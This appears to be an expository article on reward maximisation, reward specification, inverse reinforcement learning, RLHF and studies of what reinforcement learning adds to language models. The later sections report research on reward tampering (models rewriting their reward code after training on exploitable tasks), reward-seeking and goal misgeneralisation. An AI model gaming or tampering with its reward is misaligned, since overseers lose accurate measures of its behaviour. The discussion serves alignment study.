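# The Reward-Maximisation Hypothesis and the Move from Specified Rewards to Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Preference Learning

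## Rewards, policies and preferences: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores what it does. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence as a whole serves to maximise reward. Their proposal is contested, but it makes a practical question more important: if a reward can drive intelligent behaviour, where should the reward come from? A designer can write it down as a rule, or a program can infer it from what people do or say they prefer. Since about 2000, a growing body of research has pursued the second approach.

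### Agents, policies and returns

When a robot cleans a kitchen, its control program is the *agent*, and everything the program acts on is the *environment*. By convention, the environment includes the robot's own arms and wheels, because the program can send them commands but cannot alter them at will. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment changes. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the *policy*, and it learns by changing that rule. The policy maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each available action.

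The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, for example +1 when a clean plate reaches the shelf, −5 when a plate breaks and 0 otherwise. Textbooks usually count it as part of the environment, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot, because it defines the task and the agent should not be able to rewrite it.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time, and not the reward at any single step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives the usual formula:

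G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose three steps bring rewards of 1, 0 and 4, and γ is 0.5. The return is 1 + (0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 4) = 2. Without discounting it would be 5. We can also calculate the return backwards. The last step is worth 4, the middle step is worth 0 + (0.5 × 4) = 2, and the first is worth 1 + (0.5 × 2) = 2. Many learning algorithms use this backward relation to estimate the value of a step from the estimated value of the next one. Since the outcome of an action is often uncertain, the agent maximises the *expected* return, an average over the possible outcomes.

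In Murphy's account, discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no end, and it favours early rewards so that the agent does not delay. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

The choice of γ can also change which behaviour is best. At γ = 0.5, the reward sequence 1, 0, 4 has a return of 2 and the sequence 2, 1, 0 has a return of 2.5, so the second is better. At γ = 1, their returns are 5 and 3, so the first is better. A designer who chooses the rewards carefully but leaves the discount factor at its default has therefore chosen only part of the goal deliberately.

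### Preference, utility and reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward learned from human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. These fields have different words for what is good or wanted, and writers on RLHF often switch from one term to another.

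A *preference* is an ordering of options. For example, someone may prefer a clean kitchen with one broken plate to a dirty kitchen with every plate intact, without assigning a number to either. A *utility* is a number assigned to a whole outcome, such as an entire evening's cleaning. A *reward* is a number assigned to one step of the cleaning, and the value of the whole evening is the sum of these rewards.

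*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) fits rewards, policies and preferences into one framework. It starts with a person's preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. If those preferences meet four consistency conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the person does. Suppose a spotless kitchen has utility 10, a half-clean one 4 and a wrecked one 0. Besides ranking the kitchens, these numbers imply that the person is indifferent between a half-clean kitchen for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of a spotless kitchen and a 60% chance of a wrecked one. The scale is arbitrary, so utilities of 21, 9 and 1 would represent the same preferences.

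Getting from a utility to a reward takes a further condition. Bowling and colleagues require that the utility of a history equal the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest:

u(first step, then the rest) = r(first step) + γ · u(the rest)

Not every utility function breaks up in this way. If the robot wipes the counter and then sweeps the floor, the kitchen ends up clean. If it sweeps first, crumbs from the counter end up on the floor. A utility function can assign 10 to the first order and 4 to the second. A reward that depends only on the action, with a fixed amount for wiping and another for sweeping, gives both orders the same total when there is no discounting. The designer would have to make the reward depend on something more, such as a camera's view of the crumbs.

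Preferences can also be derived from rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says that a reward function *generates* a person's preferences if the person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever the first has the higher total reward. If a reward function does generate a person's preferences, each comparison the person makes is evidence about that function, and a program can try to recover it.

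The assumption may not fit real people well. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that reinforcement learning adopted the idea of a stable reward, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same number. Human preferences drift over time, and the way a screen displays the options can sway them. A program can still fit a reward to people's comparisons, but that reward summarises what certain people chose under certain conditions, which may differ from what they value.

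### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF that the model predicts the next token from those so far, and that repeating this step produces a whole response. This fits the definition of a policy. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, including a special one that ends the response.

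In RLHF the reward normally arrives once, after the last token, and the discount factor is 1. If a response of 200 tokens earns a score of 3, its rewards are 199 zeros and one 3, and its return is 3. Researchers therefore often treat the entire response as a single action. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses r(x, y) for the reward given to a response y to a prompt x. The difference between utility and reward almost disappears here, because one number covers the whole outcome. It matters again when a model works through a long task, such as editing files and running programs, and some of the steps earn their own rewards.

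Two stages of training usually come before any reward. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a policy that continues text plausibly but does not necessarily answer questions well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting a webpage is not the same goal as following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

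In *supervised fine-tuning*, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations until it produces similar ones. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train the model to reproduce text that people wrote, rather than to maximise a score for the quality of its own responses.

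Once a reward does enter, training moves the policy away from where it started, and researchers want to know how far. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For a given prompt x it is

KL(new, old) = the average of log [ new(y | x) / old(y | x) ], over responses y drawn from the new policy,

where new(y | x) is the probability that the new policy gives to response y. To estimate it, one samples responses from the new policy, checks how much more probable each has become, and averages the logarithms of those ratios.

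For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The old policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. The divergence would be zero if the two policies were identical, and large if the new policy favoured an answer that the old one almost never gave.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it "KL distance". Lambert used that term in his course and later corrected it. In the example, swapping the two policies gives about 0.51 instead of 0.37. The order matters in RLHF, where training typically maximises the reward minus a multiple of the new policy's divergence from its starting point. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the subtracted term as a penalty for drifting.

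### Three sources of a reward

Suppose the kitchen robot has no reward function yet. The designer could write one, but Christiano and colleagues see a difficulty with this in a similar example, a robot that must clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors. A camera can detect that the counter is bare, but that does not mean the kitchen is clean, and a robot rewarded for bare counters could earn its reward by pushing everything into a drawer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raise the same problem for household robots and for cars in city traffic, where success is hard to define formally, let alone measure.

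A second possibility is to let the system watch a person clean. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Plain imitation, such as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, copies the behaviour without inferring a reward function. The advantage of inferring the reward is that a robot could then work out its own way of earning it, in a kitchen with a different layout or with arms unlike a person's.

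Christiano and colleagues observe that people cannot easily demonstrate a task for a machine with many joints and a very non-human shape. Kaufmann and colleagues add that systems trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform their demonstrators, and that people often do not behave as they would want a machine to. For example, someone who leaves the pans until morning may still want the robot to wash them tonight.

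The remaining route requires less of the person, who looks at two cleaned kitchens and says which is better. The person has to recognise the better result, but does not have to be good at cleaning or able to explain what makes a kitchen clean. A program fits a reward function to many such judgements, and the agent trains against that function. Christiano and colleagues rejected having the person score everything the robot does, because deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and scoring it all would take far too much of the person's time. With a learned reward function, the person is not needed for most of those hours.

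Whether the reward function is specified or learned, the agent maximises it, and it can be wrong. Learning the reward replaces the designer's guess about what to write with a guess about what people's actions or choices reveal. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. Few people would collect preference comparisons for chess, where the rules already define a win.

### The order of events

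The turn to learned rewards was two decades old when Silver and his co-authors published the reward-maximisation hypothesis in 2021. Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, according to the forum LessWrong, and his paper with Andrew Ng followed in 2000. In 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton put forward his *reward hypothesis* that all goals amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. In 2011 two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which Kaufmann and colleagues treat as the forerunner of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues applied preference comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots. Other researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and 2020, for tasks such as summarising text. InstructGPT followed in 2022.

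The reasons researchers gave at the time support the same conclusion as the dates. Christiano and colleagues wanted to handle tasks whose goals are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". Ouyang and colleagues present their work as an application of RLHF and trace it to the 2017 paper and the language experiments that followed.

RLHF did not grow directly out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Christiano and colleagues relate their method to a cooperative version of IRL, but Lambert, Gilbert and Zick find little mention of IRL in the RLHF literature, although both methods infer a reward from human data. They attribute this to the path engineers happened to take towards a method that trained stably.

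Sutton's name is on both the 2004 hypothesis and the 2021 one, and the two are easy to confuse. Abel and Herrmann (2025) present them under separate names in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture. The 2004 hypothesis concerns whether a reward can express goals, while the 2021 hypothesis concerns whether the abilities that make up intelligence serve to maximise a reward. Someone could accept that a reward can express every goal and still doubt that maximising one would produce perception, language or social skill.

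## The claim that intelligence serves reward maximisation

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their hypothesis gives all these abilities one objective, whereas researchers in artificial intelligence have usually given each its own. They trained vision systems to label objects, built language systems around parsing, and studied social behaviour as an equilibrium among players of a game.

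### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the premise that an animal or machine needs many abilities to do well in a complicated environment. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, pick them up, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Its perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve a single reward, satiation.

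Silver and colleagues argue that behaviour which maximises reward in such a world must exhibit these abilities. A squirrel that forgot where it hid its food would end the winter hungrier than one that remembered, so maximising reward requires remembering. They think this explains more than the older approach did, because the objective of telling crocodiles from logs describes what an ability does, while the objective of staying alive also explains why an animal has it.

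"Reward is Enough" then argues that many other rewards would have the same effect. Suppose an agent earns +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To maximise this reward, it may need to classify pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand how tides move stones, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and perhaps build a corporation that collects them. A designer can always produce a behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding every grammatical sentence. The hypothesis is stronger because it implies that language would also appear under a reward for food, cleanliness or pebbles, if language helps the agent earn that reward.

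The hypothesis does not specify how an agent comes to maximise its reward. It allows for innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle must be able to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would in practice develop general intelligence. A biologist could accept the hypothesis as an account of squirrels' intelligence and still doubt that anyone will build a general intelligence this way.

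Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded it for either. In chess, the same method produced different abilities, such as attention to king safety and the mobility of pieces. Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment, so extending these results to the natural world is an extrapolation.

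### Testing the premises

The argument depends heavily on the environment. In an empty room with a lever that dispenses pebbles, the pebble collector would only need to press the lever. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent's particular abilities depend on what it encounters. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides based on the paper, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better name for the claim.

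The range of suitable rewards also has limits. An agent that receives +1 for every second it stands still has little reason to learn anything. Even the pebble reward depends on the discount factor. If each step lasts a second and γ is 0.9, a pebble collected a minute from now is worth about 0.002 of a pebble collected at once, so the agent has almost no incentive to start a slow project such as opening a quarry. Silver and colleagues say that intelligence "may be quite robust" to the choice of reward, which is weaker than claiming that any reward will do.

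The inference from maximising reward to having the abilities has drawn the sharpest criticism. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls it circular. *Reward is enough* describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measures the achievement of goals by reward, so explaining intelligence by reward maximisation amounts to explaining it by itself. Roitblat compares this to the medical candidate in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* who, when asked why opium causes sleep, answers that it has a sleep-inducing power.

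The most general form of the hypothesis cannot be tested, because if intelligence simply means success at getting reward, no observation could count against the claim that it serves to get reward. Claims about particular abilities are less vulnerable to this objection because they could turn out to be false. For example, a robot rewarded for a clean kitchen might never learn to talk to children about their mess.

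However, finding an ability alongside a reward does not show that the reward produced it. Roitblat borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice look purposeful, but they exist because a dome resting on four arches leaves such spaces. An ability could also be a by-product of something else. The squirrel example cannot rule this out because it begins with a squirrel that already has its abilities. A better test would vary the environment and see whether abilities appear where the reward requires them and not elsewhere. AlphaZero's different skills in Go and chess are a small step towards such a test.

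A further weakness is that the inference applies only to behaviour that maximises reward. Real agents fall short, and an agent can earn a good deal of reward without the abilities needed to maximise it. The conjecture concerns whether learning gets far enough to produce those abilities.

### Where the raw material comes from

Roitblat's TechTalks essay also attacks the conjecture. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that the agent already takes, so those actions must have some other source. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. AlphaZero, in Roitblat's view, started with a great deal of human knowledge. Its designers supplied the rules, a way of encoding the board, a list of legal moves and a search procedure for looking ahead. It did not have to discover that Go is a game or that players take turns, or work out its own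 way of representing the problem.

Silver and colleagues concede that they offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning no assurance that an agent will learn from a practical amount of experience, and that one can construct environments where learning fails. They answer that an agent can also learn by predicting future reward, predicting its own observations, or watching other agents, and can use what it learns to earn more reward later. This makes the conjecture more plausible but less simple, because success then depends on how well these other kinds of learning work.

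Silver and colleagues doubt that any of those other kinds of learning would be enough by itself. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions, just as a perfect weather forecast does not settle whether to go out. Imitation does provide actions, but they expect it to be limited to what people already do. They expect learning from a fixed body of data to be limited in a similar way, since a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They treat reproductive success, in the case of evolution, as one possible reward among many. Evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, but learning from rewards during life also helps explain what the adult can do.

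If natural selection counts as reward maximisation, as the reply on evolution holds, then the history of life supports the hypothesis. But it gives little support to a conjecture about an agent that learns within a single lifetime, because evolution needed enormous numbers of organisms and most of what it produced is not intelligent.

*Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response to the paper, raises a separate objection about whether a single number can express a goal.

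### What language models show

When *Reward is enough* appeared, predicting text had already produced systems with broad linguistic ability. Silver and colleagues acknowledged this success but doubted that prediction would be enough for language used with a purpose, such as negotiating over food or planning how to control a new disease. Developers later combined prediction with reinforcement learning, pretraining models on text first and applying reinforcement learning afterwards.

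This order of training is awkward for the conjecture that maximising reward is a practical route to intelligence, because the models acquired much of their knowledge and fluency from human-written text before they were trained on any reward. It does not refute the hypothesis, which allows a reward-maximising agent to get its knowledge from anywhere, but it raises the question of what the later stage contributes. Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* renewed the case for learning from experience, and in the same year a series of experiments began to measure the later stage's contribution directly.

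Most of these experiments use *verifiable rewards*, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. A program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers then compare the trained model with its *base model*, the version before reinforcement learning, on *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 gives a rough idea of how many problems the model can solve at all.

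*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for several families of models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

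Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid steps. They also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions. They concluded that this training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model solved problems that its base model could not.

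However, pass@k is a lenient test when k is large. A model that solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises the 2% to 90%, pass@128 rises only from about 92% to nearly 100%, yet anyone who wants one reliable answer would say the model had learned to solve the problem.

### Selecting among existing strategies

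Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined what reinforcement learning changes in a small base model, Qwen3-4B. The base model solved 10.0% of 120 problems from a competition for strong American school students, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3%. The researchers then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

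Some of the gain came from the opening word "Alright", which the trained model always used. Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The later token choices mattered more. Using the base model's own most likely token where the two models disagreed raised accuracy to only 14.7%, so choosing the most likely token did not by itself explain the improvement. The gain came from a few tokens, but each token taken from the trained model changed what the base model wrote next, which made the combined system's responses nearly twice as long as the base model's.

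In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model had learned before reinforcement learning began. They invented arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for numbers. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards. They first used supervised learning to train one group of models on only forward solutions, another on only backward solutions, and a third on a random mixture. All three groups then scored about 80% on problems of two to five steps.

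The models' results then diverged after reinforcement learning on harder problems, with six to nine steps. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models that had seen both strategies reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which strategy suited which problem. The models also became better at carrying out the strategies they had, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear. This is close to Roitblat's picture of learning as selection. The result comes from one model of 1.5 billion parameters and a task with two obvious strategies, so it shows that selection can account for a large gain, but not that reinforcement learning works only by selection.

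### When training goes beyond the base model

There is a mathematical reason why this kind of training can stall on hard problems. In a popular algorithm called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning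 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that are too hard for it.

Partial credit can solve this problem. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based a new programming language, which no model had seen, on an old puzzle game about sorting coloured tapes. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every problem. Rewarding only complete solutions produced no progress, as the formula implies. The researchers instead began by rewarding the fraction of test cases that a program passed, and switched to the all-or-nothing reward once the model occasionally produced complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and by the end it solved all the test puzzles within the allowed attempts.

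This is the clearest counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning only improves abilities a model already has. It also supports Roitblat in one respect, because success depended on people designing a reward that the model could begin to earn. The pebble example leaves out this difficulty, that a beginner may never receive a reward that takes great ability to maximise.

Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained the model on a small number of worked solutions from a teacher model, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning it was 0.5 points lower. The teacher's solutions contributed to the gain, so it cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

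Nobody knows exactly what a commercial base model saw in pretraining, which complicates all these comparisons. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories that needed two to ten operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by as much as 42% when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had mastered. Training on problems that were too easy or much too hard brought no such gain.

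Pretraining still limited reinforcement learning, which carried the model's skills over to a type of story when it made up 1% of the pretraining data but not when it made up 0.1% or less. Much of the disagreement in the debate arose because the two sides had mostly studied different ranges of difficulty.

"Sharpening" can produce something new. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 7,500 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 98%, it will succeed about 45% of the time. None of the steps is new, but the earlier model would almost never have produced the complete solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this account, in which training improves the individual steps until the model can combine them into solutions that were absent before.

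Mastering individual skills may not be enough, though. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded some models for single operations on lists and other data structures, and others for whole sequences of operations. Training on sequences maintained or improved performance on single operations, but training on single operations did not reliably help with sequences, where the model must switch between skills and keep track of intermediate results. The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions, using short problems for both. Supervised models did well on short problems, but their performance fell sharply on longer ones, where models trained with reinforcement learning held up better. This fits Silver and colleagues' suspicion that models trained by imitation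 stay close to their examples.

The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can add abilities when the model sometimes succeeds or can earn partial credit. Otherwise, training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. The models were small by current standards, and several training runs lasted fewer than a thousand steps, so the results could be different in the much longer runs at leading laboratories.

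### Capability as evidence about the reward

If many different rewards lead to similar abilities, an agent's abilities reveal little about whether its reward was the right one. Silver and colleagues list other rewards that a kitchen robot could maximise, such as a healthy-eating index or positive feedback from its user, and expect all of them to lead to perception and skilled handling. Someone who watched the robot stack plates perfectly could not tell which of these rewards it had been trained on. The robot's behaviour would differ only where the rewards conflict, for example when a meal pleases the user but is bad for them.

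Language models are a more extreme case, because some improve even when the reward contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised for mathematics. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or became worse. The gains also largely disappeared on problems from a more recent competition.

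Random rewards may have helped the Qwen model because it had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could complete the text in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training and again found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but did little for Llama, or harmed it. It also found that the format of the test prompts did not suit the base model, which probably made its starting score too low. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting used to the format.

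Memorised test questions cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two snapshots of the same model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more task-focused text had begun. They then trained each snapshot 16 times, using the same responses and the same random rewards for both snapshots. With responses written by the earlier snapshot, the later one gained 4.5 points on average, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80%. The earlier snapshot gained 0.6 points on average and never finished above 9.5%. The averages are a better guide than the best runs to what random rewards usually do.

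Mao and colleagues conclude that the starting model and the prompt determine much of the result. A random reward sometimes reinforces, by chance, a useful behaviour that the model already has. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that a reward is good unless the same model was also trained with a random or deliberately wrong reward for comparison.

The reward therefore needs its own check, and the original paper allows for one. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues write that the kitchen robot's cleanliness might be "judged by occasional human inspection". They also mention thumbs-up buttons, surveys and spoken comments as possible sources of reward, and say that human feedback could capture goals that people recognise only when they see them. The hypothesis does not require a designer to write the reward down. But an inspector can miss what the robot has pushed into a drawer,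 just as a camera that registers only bare counters can.

### Three meanings of "maximising reward"

The phrase "the agent maximises reward" can mean three things, and arguments about alignment often move between them.

- **A description of behaviour.** An observer finds that the squirrel acts as if it were maximising satiation. This leaves open what goes on in its brain.
- **A training signal.** An algorithm uses the reward to decide how to change the agent's policy.
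- **A goal of the system itself.** The agent has some internal representation of reward and chooses actions because it expects them to bring more.

The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, worded as "can be understood as", mainly fits the first meaning, and their conjecture about learning fits the second. Neither implies the third, but some well-known fears about advanced AI depend on it, such as the fear that a system will seize control of the computer that calculates its reward.

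This distinction is central to Alex Turner's 2022 LessWrong essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that in common forms of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to a rewarded action. Suppose the kitchen robot earns a reward for each clean plate. Training strengthens its tendency to notice dirty plates and wash them. If the robot has never tampered with its reward counter, training has never strengthened a tendency to do so. The robot could therefore end up disposed to wash plates and indifferent to the counter. After training, it may receive no reward at all, but it continues to act on the dispositions it acquired.

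The language-model experiments fit this account well. A model that improves under coin-flip rewards cannot have done so by working out what earns reward, because the rewards are random. The habit of starting with "Alright" also looks more like a disposition left by training than part of a plan to obtain a high score.

There are two main replies to Turner's argument. One is that some agents do use predicted reward when they choose actions. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that it predicts will lead to a win, so the second and third meanings are closer together for such systems. The other is Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that a capable model which knew how it was being trained might score best by aiming directly at whatever its trainers reward, including what they reward by mistake. Training would then strengthen that aim. Turner's argument shows that reinforcement learning does not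 automatically produce reward-seeking, but it does not rule it out.

Later evidence suggests that training can, at least occasionally, lead a model to tamper with its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks with flaws that the models could exploit, beginning with flattery of the user. In well under 1% of trials on a final task that they had not been trained on, the models rewrote the code that calculated their reward. The experiment shows that exploiting flaws can generalise to new tasks, but because the researchers designed the earlier tasks to encourage it, the results don't measure how common this behaviour is in ordinary training.

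### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn a goal that is neither the reward nor what the designer intended. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to reach it reliably, even in levels it had never seen.

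The researchers then moved the coin to other places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran to the right-hand end of the level, often passing the coin on the way. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Getting the coin and going to the far right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward provided no basis for favouring either goal.

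The reward function in CoinRun was correct. It gave reward only for getting the coin, and it would have scored the agent correctly in the new levels too. This makes CoinRun a harder case for alignment than the kitchen robot with the unsuitable reward, because checking the reward function would not have revealed the problem.

For a small game-playing network, it may be more accurate to say that the agent has a habit of moving right than that it has a goal. Either way, it competently does something its designers did not want. The researchers found that placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less frequent. To apply that remedy, a designer has to notice that the coin and the right-hand wall always occur together. This is easy to see in a game with one coin, but the text and tasks used to train a language model may contain a very large number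 of such coincidences, and nobody has a list of them.

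## Which goals a reward can express

The goal in CoinRun was to reach a coin, and the game's designers could easily turn that goal into a reward. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that every goal can be turned into a reward. He wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

Evidence for the 2021 hypothesis about abilities would not settle this claim about goals. If the pebble collector learned to navigate beaches and negotiate with people, that would not show that any reward captures what it means to be a good neighbour.

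Bowling and colleagues explain why the older reward hypothesis matters by pairing it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy was right about intelligence and Sutton about goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but they neither confirm nor refute it.

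### Goals as preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. A policy in an uncertain environment produces such a gamble. For example, a kitchen robot's policy might give a 90% chance of a spotless kitchen and a 10% chance of a broken plate. They assume that a person prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, the person always prefers the first policy's gamble. A cleaning policy that starts slowly therefore still counts as better if the person always prefers its gamble from the third hour onwards.

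The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms then require these preferences to be consistent:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this axiom, but someone who has no answer does not.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car also prefers the train to the car.
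- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss of the same coin between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: suppose a traveller likes window seats best, aisle seats next and middle seats least. Some gamble between a window seat and a middle seat is exactly as good to the traveller as a certain aisle seat.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining a choice between two bets on a coin that has already been tossed, with the result hidden. If the coin landed on one side, both bets give chocolate. If it landed on the other, one bet gives an apple and the other a banana. Either way, a person who prefers apples to bananas has no reason to choose the banana bet.

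Continuity is what turns a ranking into numbers, because the odds at which the traveller becomes indifferent fix the utility of the aisle seat.

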